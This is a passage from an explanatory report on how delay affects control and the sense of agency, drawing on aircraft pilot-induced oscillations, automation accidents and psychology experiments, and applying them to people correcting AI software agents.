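| 3 rad/s | 0.3 s | 52° | 38° |
| 3 rad/s | 0.5 s | 86° | 4° |
| 3 rad/s | 0.55 s | 95° | −5° (unstable) |
| 1.8 rad/s | 0.5 s | 52° | 38° |

At 3 radians per second, the limit is a delay of about 0.52 seconds. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a pilot's oscillations die away very slowly, and another 0.05 seconds would make them grow. To restore the original 38° margin, the pilot has to slow down to 1.8 radians per second.

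A pilot with a long delay has to slow down to stay stable, which makes the pilot less accurate. McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb for following a fairly slow target is that the typical error is inversely proportional to ω_c. Lowering ω_c from 3 to 1.8 radians per second would therefore make the error about two-thirds larger. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* applies the same reasoning to remote control and proposes a hand controller that resists the operator's movements so that she can't correct too fast for the delay.

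### Delay limits for military aircraft

The US military specification *Flying Qualities of Piloted Airplanes (1980)*, or MIL-F-8785C, grades aircraft on three levels. At Level 1, the aircraft is clearly adequate for its mission. At Level 3, the pilot can still control it safely, but has too much to do, can't carry out the mission adequately, or both. Engineers usually quote its limits on the delay between a pilot's input and the aircraft's response as 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds for Levels 1, 2 and 3.

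The model's τ includes the pilot's own delay as well as the aircraft's, so these limits are less strict than they look beside the half-second in the example above. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare says a person's delay is typically 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. If the pilot's delay is 0.2 seconds and the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second, the phase margin is 38° at the Level 1 limit, 21° at Level 2 and 13° at Level 3. This is only a rough check on the quoted limits, but it shows that an aircraft's delay can use up most of the margin even when it is too short to matter to most people in ordinary life.

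### Pilot-induced oscillation

When this kind of oscillation occurs between a pilot and an aircraft, engineers call it pilot-induced oscillation, or PIO. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses "pilot-involved" instead, because most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design, especially in its control system. Investigators can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the pilot usually can't do so during the event.

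In a 1960 test flight of the T-38, a jet trainer, the automatic stability system started a small oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the system off and tried to steady the aircraft himself. A new oscillation began, slightly faster than one cycle per second. It reached 5 g in each direction almost at once and then 8 g, close to the most the aircraft could withstand, and ended when he stopped trying to control it.

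Letting go of the controls works only if the aircraft is stable by itself and has enough height. Severe oscillations tend to occur during tasks when the pilot can't let go, such as landing and mid-air refuelling, which require quick, precise responses.

The Space Shuttle's landing tests ended with such a case on 26 October 1977. NASA had been releasing an unpowered Shuttle from the back of a Boeing 747 to glide down. The Shuttle was fly-by-wire, meaning a computer turned the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, the hinged parts that steer an aircraft. The first four landings, on a wide dry lakebed, went well, and the Shuttle's pitch control earned a rating of about 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On the fifth flight, the pilot attempted a precise landing on a runway.

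According to *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing* (Smith, 1981), the pilot tried to adjust the rate of descent by raising and lowering the nose. His inputs swung through more than 20° about once every two seconds, and the nose began to oscillate. The control surfaces on the wings could not keep up. These surfaces also controlled roll, but the computers gave priority to pitch, so when the Shuttle rolled to the right at touchdown, the pilot had too little roll control and a second oscillation began. The two oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds in total.

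Smith cites an estimate that the control system contained up to 0.38 seconds of delay. Adding 0.14 seconds for the pilot, the shorter of the two example delays above, gives 0.52 seconds. That is the longest delay the crossover model allows at roughly 3 radians per second, the frequency of the oscillation. The match is this close partly by luck, since 0.38 seconds is an upper estimate and the 0.14 seconds comes from a different pilot.

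Earlier simulations had suggested that the Shuttle was prone to such oscillations, but none had appeared in four good landings. After the fifth, engineers added a filter to the pilot's inputs to suppress the oscillations. NASA also changed its operating procedures, according to *Active Control Technology Experience with the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime* (Powers, 1984).

### Rate limiting

The Shuttle's control surfaces could not keep up because the computers limited them to 20° per second. If a pilot's inputs call for a surface to swing 10° either way at 3 radians per second, the surface has to move at up to 30° per second. It falls behind, and when the pilot reverses the stick, the surface is still moving towards the previous command. In Smith's simulation of this case, the surface moved at its maximum speed more than 90% of the time. With inputs this large, rate limiting added about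 50° of phase lag to the Shuttle's pitch response, equivalent to almost 0.3 seconds of extra delay at 3 radians per second.

Rate limiting is especially dangerous because the delay depends on how large and fast the pilot's inputs are. The aircraft responds promptly to small movements but suddenly lags on larger ones, and a pilot who gets no response is likely to push harder, which makes the delay longer. The National Research Council compares this to a cliff because the aircraft can handle well until just before the pilot loses control.

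Navy testers found such a cliff in an F-14 fighter whose backup control system moved the tail surfaces at only 10° per second instead of 35°. They were testing whether a pilot could still refuel from a tanker aircraft, which requires steering a probe into a basket at the end of a hose. They approached the tanker in stages, and the F-14 handled well up to about five feet from the basket. As soon as the probe made contact, the fighter pitched so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail with its wings vertical.

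A later test showed why the gradual approach had given no warning. Until the last few feet, the pilot had been lining up with the tanker's body, where an error of a few feet didn't matter. He then switched to the basket, where he had to be accurate to within inches, and his inputs tripled in size within seconds.

In some older aircraft, the stick became harder to move when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, which gave the pilot a hint that they were falling behind. A fly-by-wire stick has no physical connection to the surfaces, so it feels the same whether or not they are keeping up, unless the designers build in some resistance.

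Researchers still disagree about how much rate limiting causes these oscillations and how much it only makes them worse. Mitchell, Kish and Seo, in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, point out that many of the aircraft involved seem to have been prone to oscillation before they reached the limit. If so, a faster control surface would have made the accident less severe without removing its cause.

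### The Gripen crashes

The Swedish Gripen fighter is aerodynamically unstable. This makes it agile, but human senses and reactions are too slow for a pilot to fly it unaided, so a computer keeps it stable with constant small movements of the control surfaces. The pilot steers with the same surfaces, so when they are moving as fast as they can, both the pilot's control and the aircraft's stability suffer. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two engineers at Saab, which makes the Gripen, write that an aircraft of this type typically has a phase margin of 45° and that this rate limiting drastically reduces it.

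The first Gripen crashed in February 1989. It was coming in to land from its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. The same pilot was flying a second Gripen when it crashed during a display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation authority, Statens haverikommission, traces both crashes to flaws in the control system.

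In 1993, the pilot moved the stick right to level the wings as he came out of a slow left turn. The aircraft rolled about 20° too far. He corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, and the control surfaces began moving at their maximum speed. The aircraft's response to the stick became more delayed in both roll and pitch, and the aircraft began to oscillate. He then pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the stabilising system was raising the nose at the same moment, and together they raised it so fast that the aircraft stalled. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after he began to leave the turn, and he ejected at 6.2 seconds.

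According to an analysis quoted by the National Research Council, the delay in pitch rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. In the crossover model, a pilot facing a 0.8-second delay has to keep his corrections below about 2 radians per second to avoid a growing oscillation, even if he adds no delay himself. He would have had to recognise the change and slow his corrections within a second or two, while the aircraft was rolling and pitching near the ground.

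The Gripen did have a warning for rate limiting, but Saab had delayed all warnings by about one second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how this would affect each one. The warning appeared about a second after the pilot pulled back hard, by which time he could no longer recover the aircraft. The investigators also doubted that a pilot would notice an ordinary warning light in such a situation.

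The pilot had also made mistakes, flying the turn lower than the display plan allowed and with the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow. He survived unhurt, but about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor, and one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

He told investigators that when he lowered the nose, it was as if the aircraft was sitting on top of a ball. Similarly, the National Research Council reports that pilots in severe oscillations often feel completely disconnected from the aircraft, even though their own inputs are keeping the oscillation going.

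Saab later added 11 filters to the Gripen's control software. According to Flight International, they limit the effect of the stick as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed, and remove the delay that built up when the pilot quickly reversed direction.

### When a computer changes what an input means

A computer between a person and a machine can also change what an input does. A delayed input eventually has its usual effect. If an input has a different effect or none, however long the pilot waits, the computer has reinterpreted it.

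Most reinterpretation is useful. In the Gripen, a given stick angle calls for the same g-force at any speed, so the pilot doesn't have to remember how sensitive the controls are at each speed. Many fly-by-wire aircraft have flight-envelope protection, which limits inputs that would stall or overload the aircraft, so a pilot can pull back as hard as possible in an emergency. Fly-by-wire also saves weight and can soften the effect of gusts. Almost every fly-by-wire aircraft that the National Research Council reviewed had some unwanted interaction with its pilots during development, but the council doesn't consider the technology inherently more prone to oscillation than older controls.

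Problems arise when the effect of an input changes without the pilot realising. In April 1992, the pilot of a YF-22 prototype fighter raised the landing gear while flying low over a runway. This automatically changed the control settings, so the same stick movement produced a much larger change in pitch. The aircraft oscillated four or five times and hit the runway. The pilot thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. The designers had never intended those settings for low, slow flight, and the test team had not followed a rule to switch off the system that steers the engine exhaust.

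A correction can also have no effect, even if it is the right one. The pilot of a Tornado, a strike aircraft, misread two autopilot actions near the ground, switched the autopilot off and took over. He tried to stop a slow roll, but the tail surfaces were already being used to control pitch, which had priority, so the computer did not pass on his roll command.

In 1994, the crew and the autopilot of a China Airlines A300 worked against each other during an approach to Nagoya, Japan. A pilot accidentally selected go-around, a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot, perhaps expecting it to return to the approach. The pilot pushed the nose down with one set of tail surfaces while the autopilot raised it with another. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot and added thrust, the nose rose to 52.6° and the aircraft stalled at 1,800 feet,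 too low to recover.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after losing its stall protection. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a different control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into movements of the aircraft. The normal law would have prevented a stall even if a pilot held the stick fully back, but the new one did not, and one pilot's sustained nose-up inputs stalled the aircraft. The two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so the other pilot could not feel those inputs through his own.

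On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The sensor gave false readings before two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down adjustments, but it didn't interrupt MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. Both crews were dealing with several other warnings, and neither regained control. Designers who make this kind of assumption give T_notice and T_decide, the first two parts of control latency, values that suit the design instead of measuring them under realistic conditions.

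AI agents have similar layers. In OpenClaw, "stop" ends the run but "Stop deleting my emails" doesn't, and delivering the longer message faster would not change that.

### Testing the analogy with a software agent

The crossover model doesn't apply directly to someone correcting a software agent. MathWorks, which sells a software version of the model, warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for discrete inputs such as a step. Messages to an agent are discrete, and a message like "Leave the invoices alone" has no size or direction that could be half a cycle late, so there is no phase margin to calculate.

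Unlike a control surface, an agent can compare a correction with the current state of the work and reply that it has already fixed the problem. Whether it does so depends partly on how it handles outdated information.

The basic mistake in the painted-line example can happen even without a continuous signal, if a person acts on an old state and the machine carries out her correction on the new one. Suppose a coding agent is adding 20% tax to the totals in an online shop, so an order of £100 should come to £120. Its overseer is following its test output.

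| Time | What happens | Total for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A test shows the total without tax. The overseer sees it and starts typing. | £100 |
| 10 s | The agent adds the tax to the price of each item. | £120 |
| 30 s | Her message arrives: "Add 20% tax to the total." The agent adds tax to the total as well. | £144 |
| 35 s | She sees £144 and starts typing again. | £144 |
| 50 s | A test fails, and the agent removes the tax it added to the total. | £120 |
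| 65 s | Her second message arrives: "That's too much, take off the 20%." The agent removes the tax from the items. | £100 |

The total was right at 10 seconds and again at 50, and each time her correction made it wrong. Each message would have been correct if it had arrived when she started typing it. The agent could have prevented the second error by asking which tax she meant, but it did what she said. After 65 seconds, the shop was back in its original state.

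The overseer's risk depends on how often the agent changes the thing she is correcting, and on how long her correction takes. If such changes come at random, on average once every T seconds, the chance of at least one during a delay of τ seconds is:

P = 1 − e^(−τ/T)

With a delay of 30 seconds, P is 39% if the agent changes the relevant code once a minute and 95% if it changes it every 10 seconds. Real changes come in bursts, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show that an overseer's chance of correcting an outdated state depends on the agent's speed multiplied by τ, just as a pilot's stability depends on ω_c multiplied by τ.

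Whether a delayed correction does harm depends largely on its wording. "Add 20% tax" describes a change, so its result depends on what the agent has done by the time it arrives. If the overseer instead writes the intended result, "A £100 order should come to £120", the correction would have been right at every point in the table. She can only do this if she knows what the result should be, which is easier for a tax calculation than for the layout of a page.

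## How is the feeling of control measured, and what does delay do to it?

A delay between an action and its result can weaken the feeling of control as well as control itself. This may have happened to the pilots who felt disconnected from an oscillating aircraft. Psychologists usually study the feeling with simpler tasks, such as pressing a key that triggers a tone or a flash. Longer delays tend to weaken people's sense of having caused the result, but the size of the effect depends on the delay people expect and on how researchers measure the feeling.

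### Predicting a result and inferring its cause

According to the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of the command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see, hear and feel, then compares that prediction with what the person actually senses. The person feels that she caused the result if the two match, but the feeling weakens if the result is late, different or missing. People barely notice this feeling while everything goes as expected. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) cites work suggesting that they are most aware of it when an action goes wrong.

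A virtual-reality experiment in *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* supports the model. Delaying the picture of people's movements greatly lowered their ratings of agency. Altering the picture to fit what people would have predicted raised the ratings, even though the picture then misrepresented how they had moved.

Prediction can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes feel control over movements they didn't make. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which an experimenter stood behind each participant and reached forward through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants reported feeling some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced in advance.

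People also infer control from success. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. A trial counted as a success if the target happened to be white when the dot arrived. Participants rated their control higher after successes than after failures, even though their steering was almost identical in both. They also rated it higher when the dot responded with less delay.

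In 2008, Synofzik and colleagues accounted for both prediction and inference by separating the immediate feeling of agency from the considered judgement of agency. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014), Limerick, Coyle and Moore explain that the feeling depends more on signals from the body and senses, and the judgement more on beliefs and context.

According to a related theory, cue integration, people combine all these clues and give the most weight to those that seem most reliable. When a delay makes sensory clues unreliable, people rely more on the outcome. An overseer who sends a stop message and then sees the deletions end may conclude that she stopped them, even if the agent had finished on its own.

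### Ratings, clocks and estimated intervals

Researchers usually measure the judgement of agency by asking participants, after each trial or at the end of the session, to rate how much control they felt or how far they caused the result. This works for almost any task, but the answers depend on how carefully people respond. Bart and Rieger (2026), in *Is timing everything?*, excluded 23 of their 160 participants for clicking practically the same point on the scale in every trial.

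The wording of the instructions also affects what a rating means. Wen, Yamashita and Asama, in *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, told participants to give a high agency rating if a dot followed all their key presses, even after an obvious delay. A high rating in that study doesn't mean the same as one from a study in which people could give a lower rating because of the delay.

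The feeling of agency is harder to measure, because asking people about it makes them reflect. Researchers often use intentional binding instead, the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. The original method uses a Libet clock, whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one baseline block of trials, the participant presses a key whenever she likes and reports where the hand was when she pressed it. In the other, she only hears a tone and reports where the hand was when she heard it. In further blocks, her key press causes the tone, and she reports the time of one or the other. Subtracting the baseline errors from the errors in these blocks shows how far the perceived time of each event has moved towards the other.

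The clock method measures separately how far the perceived times of the action and the outcome shift. But it takes a long time, and participants can't easily watch a clock while doing a visual task. Ivanof (2021) found that the clock's size and speed also affect the score.

In interval estimation, participants say how long the gap between action and result lasted. This method is quicker and suits more complex tasks, but it doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the result shifted. Some people are also poor at it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, gave participants practice with the true delays and repeated the practice before later blocks. They still excluded five of 46 people because their estimates didn't reliably distinguish 300 milliseconds from 700.

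Suppose a participant presses a key, hears a tone 500 milliseconds later and judges the gap to be 440 milliseconds. Her score is:

440 − 500 = −60 ms

*The sense of agency in near and far space* points out that −60 is only a judgement error and that measuring binding requires comparing it with a suitable baseline, although some researchers would treat −60 itself as the measure. If the same person judges a 500-millisecond gap to be 490 milliseconds when someone else pushes her finger down, her baseline error is −10, and binding accounts for the remaining −50. If she says 440 then too, there is no binding, because she shortens all such gaps equally.

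### The 2002 experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, used the clock to compare voluntary and involuntary movements. Nine people either pressed a key or received a magnetic pulse to the brain that made their hand twitch. In a control condition, the researchers aimed the pulse at another part of the brain, where it clicked but caused no twitch. In each case, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later.

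The table gives the average gap that participants perceived, calculated from the errors in their clock readings.

| First event | Gap implied by the baselines | Gap when the tone followed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 259 ms | 198 ms | −61 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 182 ms | 240 ms | +58 ms |
| Click without a twitch | 233 ms | 232 ms | −1 ms |

When people pressed a key voluntarily, they perceived the press as 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone that followed as 46 milliseconds earlier. When the movement was an involuntary twitch, they perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart than they were. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain specifically binds intentional actions to their effects, and called this intentional binding.

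A second experiment, with 12 students, varied the delay. When every trial in a block had the same delay, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early at a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 early at 450 and 11 early at 650. When the researchers mixed the three delays at random, the tone seemed 32 milliseconds early at the shortest delay and slightly late at the two longer ones. Binding therefore depended on both the length and the predictability of the delay.

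### How much delay weakens the sense of agency

Ratings also tend to fall within the first few hundred milliseconds of delay. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, people said "it was me" less often as delays grew from 100 to 600 milliseconds. This decline was faster when the delay was in the movement's outcome than when it was in the movement of a virtual hand.

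People don't have to notice a delay clearly for it to affect their ratings. *Absolute, not perceived, delay modulates agency judgement* found that the actual length of a delay predicted ratings better than how easily people could tell delays apart. If ratings depended on telling delays apart, a change from 100 to 200 milliseconds should lower them more than a change from 500 to 600, because doubling a delay is easier to detect than lengthening it by a fifth.

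None of this gives a threshold beyond which people stop feeling in control. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review of research relevant to artificial limbs, reports that people perceive a delay when they see their movement 200 milliseconds late. Yet in one experiment, participants who could attribute a delayed movement to themselves or to an outside cause still chose themselves at delays of up to 1,100 milliseconds. People can find a response sluggish and still be sure they caused it, so asking whether they caused it will give a higher threshold than asking whether they felt in control.

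The threshold also depends on how well the task is going. Wen and colleagues had students steer a dot to a target with the arrow keys, at delays of 0 to 480 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the target (about 32% of all presses). In those trials, students reached the target sooner, and at 480 milliseconds they were less likely to report a delay. In a second experiment, there was no target and the computer ignored 32% of presses at random. The ignored presses made people more likely to report a delay, mainly when the real delay was short.

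A delay in seeing one's own movement can also change the feeling of control. *Delayed Visual Feedback of One's Own Action Promotes Sense of Control* found that participants felt less control over a tone when it came later after their button press. But they felt more control when they saw the press itself 0.2 or 0.4 seconds late than when they saw it without delay, perhaps because the press then seemed closer in time to the tone.

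Training can reverse the usual effect of delay. Bart and Rieger showed people a cloud on a screen and had them press the space bar to produce a flash of lightning. One group practised with an immediate flash and the other with a flash 600 milliseconds after the press. Both groups then rated their control over flashes at delays from 0 to 600 milliseconds.

In the group that had practised with immediate flashes, control ratings were highest at 0 milliseconds and fell as the delay grew. For adults aged 18 to 28, the average slope amounts to a fall of about 66 points on a 100-point scale. In the group used to the delay, ratings were lowest for immediate flashes and rose with the delay, by about 30 points among the younger adults. The smaller change suggests that younger adults still gave some weight to closeness in time. Among adults aged 65 to 75, ratings fell by about 42 points in the first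 group and rose by about 42 in the second, so they may have relied on expectation alone.

Bart and Rieger told participants that the computer sometimes produced the flash itself, so an unusual delay was a clue that a participant's key press hadn't caused it. The ratings may therefore reflect how people work out causes more than how much control they feel. The experiment also had no delays longer than 600 milliseconds, so it can't show whether ratings fall again when a result comes even later than people have learned to expect.

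### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Researchers still disagree about what binding measures. Haggard and colleagues attributed it to intention, but *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* also found it when a mechanical cause produced the result. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a virtual-reality study led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, participants either acted or passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm perform the action. Binding was equally strong in both cases when the sights and sounds were matched in time and space.

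One of the study's co-authors explains the alternative, causal binding, in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). When people infer that events share a cause, they perceive them as closer together in time and space. This would also account for a result cited in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, where binding disappeared when people were led to believe that one event hadn't caused the other.

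Participants in the 2002 experiment perceived the involuntary twitches as further from the tone, even though the twitches caused it, which seems to count against this view. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers the explanation that once people judge that one event caused another, they shift the perceived gap towards the length they expect. In the baselines, participants perceived the twitch 83 milliseconds late but the key press only 6 milliseconds late, so the gap before the tone started at 182 milliseconds for the twitch and 259 for the key press. If both shifted towards about 220 milliseconds, the twitch's gap would lengthen and the key press's would shorten, regardless of intention. The fit isn't perfect, because the gaps went further and passed each other, ending at 240 milliseconds for the twitch and 198 for the key press, but with nine participants that could be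 chance.

Some evidence does link binding to agency. *The Power of Suggestion* reports that binding weakened when a hypnotic suggestion made people's own actions feel involuntary. The actions still produced their outcomes, so a purely causal account needs another explanation for the change. The suggestion may also have changed what people believed about the cause. According to *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, some studies of adults also find stronger binding when people act themselves than when they watch someone else act, although others don't. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* notes that where intention has had an effect, it was rather small.

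*Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* takes a middle position. It found no sign that binding depends on predicting the result of a movement, and suggests that controlling when the result occurs may be enough. If so, binding could still contribute to the sense of agency by making an action and its effect seem closer together.

Binding and reported agency can also move in opposite directions. People generally report more agency as they get better at a task, but *Intentional binding decreases during learning* found that binding weakened as they learned. A lower binding score therefore doesn't by itself show that people feel less in control. Researchers would first have to rule out changes in what people believed about the cause and in how well they could predict the result.

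### An avatar and a shared cursor

Two studies from 2026 show how far binding and ratings can diverge. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026), 70 students switched on a virtual lightbulb, either by pressing a button themselves or by letting an experimenter push their finger down on it. The bulb lit 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later, and after each trial the students estimated the delay and rated how much they had caused the light. The avatar's hands moved with the student's own for half the group and stayed still throughout for the other half.

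Students gave much higher ratings when they pressed the button themselves, whichever avatar they had. Binding appeared only with the responsive avatar, and only at 200 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds the effect reversed, and both groups judged the gap to be shorter when the experimenter pushed their finger. Mariano and colleagues suggest that students may have linked the light to the experimenter's action, but they did not test this directly.

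Students looked at the bulb during the task, not at their hands, so if the avatar made the difference, it was probably through what they had learned in five minutes of familiarisation. However, the responsive group had also seen a mirror and entered their answers in a different way. Finding binding in one group but not in the other also doesn't prove that the groups differ, since one result may fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. *The sense of agency in near and far space* makes this point about experiments on distance, where researchers should compare the two effects directly. Mariano and colleagues accept that their two experiments are not directly comparable.

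Woolford and Suzuki tested shared control with pairs of students. The students held motorised arms that moved a cursor on a screen, and pressed one of two virtual buttons to sound a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. Each student controlled a cursor alone, shared one with the other student, or shared one with a computer that chose a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it.

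| Who controlled the cursor | Average agency rating (−3 to +3) | Average estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| Student and another student | 0.24 | 518 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |

Students gave the shortest estimates when they shared the cursor with the computer, though the differences between the three conditions were not significant. If binding followed felt agency, those estimates should have been the longest. In that condition they had almost no say in which button they pressed, but they could still feel the button go down and learn to expect the tone.

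Within the human pairs, binding did correlate with felt agency. Students who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own solo trials, than those who said they hadn't. The students who reported pressing intentionally also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what they will feel and what will follow, and the student who leads can predict more. The evidence about leading is weaker than the rest because it comes from an exploratory analysis and a single set of ratings at the end of the session.

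### From milliseconds to minutes

Nearly all these delays are shorter than a second, while people often wait much longer for AI agents. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, roughly 75 times as long as the longest delay in Bart and Rieger's experiment. Limerick and colleagues warn that binding may not be a suitable measure for tasks on much longer timescales, although they cite a review suggesting that it can still occur. Estimating a 45-second gap also poses a practical problem, because people can count or glance at a clock. Ratings work after any delay, so they are more practical for studying overseers.

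Expectation might have the same effect when people steer agents, though these experiments didn't test that. An overseer whose agent always changes course 20 seconds after a message could come to treat that delay as normal and feel in control while she waits. Bart and Rieger's participants learned their delay over at least 150 presses, during which it was constant. A steering message in OpenClaw can take a few seconds to have an effect or, in some modes, the rest of the run, so an overseer has little chance to learn what delay to expect.

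An overseer's message appears in the chat almost as soon as she presses Enter, which is within the range of delays in these experiments. Seeing it there could be enough to give her an immediate feeling of agency, even if the agent doesn't change course until a minute later.

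## What happens to that feeling when a machine carries out the command?

In most of the experiments described so far, a person pressed a key and something happened, but when an overseer presses a key, a machine does the work and often makes its own choices. Researchers have studied this arrangement with autopilots, computer mice and computers that take instructions. Its effect on felt agency depends on which part of the work the machine takes over, and on whether researchers ask people how much control they had or measure intentional binding.

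### The same button with more automation behind it

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the participant or the computer chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to put it into effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. The computer always detected the conflict, and took over the other steps one at a time:

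| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After each trial, participants estimated the delay before the message. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The delay seemed longer and the ratings fell with each step the computer took over.

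The first three levels are the most informative because participants pressed the same button and waited the same time for the same message, and only the amount they had done beforehand differed. Leaving people the final button press therefore did not preserve their sense of agency. Someone who clicks "approve" on a plan an agent has written is in a similar position to a participant at level 3, although the experiment did not involve AI agents. At level 4, participants made no movement and judged the delay from a green light, so that result mixes the loss of control with the loss of the action.

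Berberian and colleagues also report that binding and ratings were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84 between estimated delay and rating. But each person's correlation comes from only four points, one per level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, even if they measured different things.

At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own range of delays in which binding occurs. They compare this to rats, which learn to avoid a harmful food best when they fall ill after the time digestion normally takes. The experiment had 13 participants and three trials for each combination of delay and automation level, too few to show whether such a range exists.

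### A little help and a lot of help

In the same year, *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, by Coyle, Moore and colleagues, tested computer help with a much smaller action. They analysed results from 24 people who moved a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they chose and heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after hitting it. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At its strongest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

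| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

A lower estimate means the delay seemed shorter, which Coyle and colleagues take as a sign of more felt agency. Mild help made no difference to the estimates, although participants' comments indicate that they noticed it. The estimates changed between mild and medium help, and high help had no significant further effect. The researchers conclude that there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help people without weakening their sense of agency.

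The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The change was 26 milliseconds, while the standard deviation of estimates between people was about 70 to 86 milliseconds, and the overall comparison of the four levels only just reached significance. Coyle and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their control, so nobody knows whether ratings would have changed at the same point.

The algorithm's task was also easy. There were only two targets, and they were far apart, so it was very unlikely to pull the pointer towards the wrong one. AI agents misread requests much more often, and the experiment can't show how much felt agency people lose when the help is wrong.

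How people give a command can also affect their sense of agency. In a separate experiment with 18 people, tapping one's own arm produced 109 milliseconds of binding, compared with 43 for pressing a button, although both actions caused a beep after 250 milliseconds. Didion and colleagues cite a study in which voice commands reduced the sense of agency, which may be relevant to people who speak to their agents instead of typing.

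### Acting on a prompt while busy

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested 180 people online in three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, one pressed it after an alert from the computer, and one watched the computer act. A tone followed 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later, and participants reproduced the gap by pressing the space bar twice. Meanwhile, they had to remember either two letters or eight.

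People who acted unprompted underestimated the gap before the tone by 29 milliseconds on average. Those who acted on an alert overestimated it by 31 milliseconds, and those who watched the computer overestimated it by 84. The alert accounts for slightly more than half of the difference between acting freely and only watching, even though the alerted group still chose when to press the key and their key press caused the tone.

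Remembering more letters had a clear effect only in the alerted group, whose average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters and 61 with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for mental resources. Overseers often do other work while their agents run, so they may be busy when a request for approval arrives. If the result carries over, they would feel less agency over an action they approved while distracted than over one they approved with their full attention.

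In the alerted group with two letters, binding appeared only at delays longer than 1,750 milliseconds, the reverse of the usual pattern. The researchers suggest that after a short delay, the tone seems to follow from the alert instead of the key press. This explanation is hard to accept because a longer delay moves the tone further from both the alert and the key press.

They also recommend that systems give people an alert about two seconds before they need to act. The experiment doesn't support this advice, because it varied the delay after the key press, not the time between the alert and the key press.

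### Giving an instruction to another person

Someone who gives an instruction doesn't carry out the action. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) studied this with 28 people in pairs. The leader pressed a key, which produced a tone 100 to 600 milliseconds later, and the follower pressed another key when they heard it. Both then estimated the gaps between these events.

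Leaders judged the gap between their own key press and the tone to be shorter than followers did. They also judged the gap between the tone and the follower's key press to be shorter. If binding measures felt agency, leaders had some immediate feeling of agency over what the follower did.

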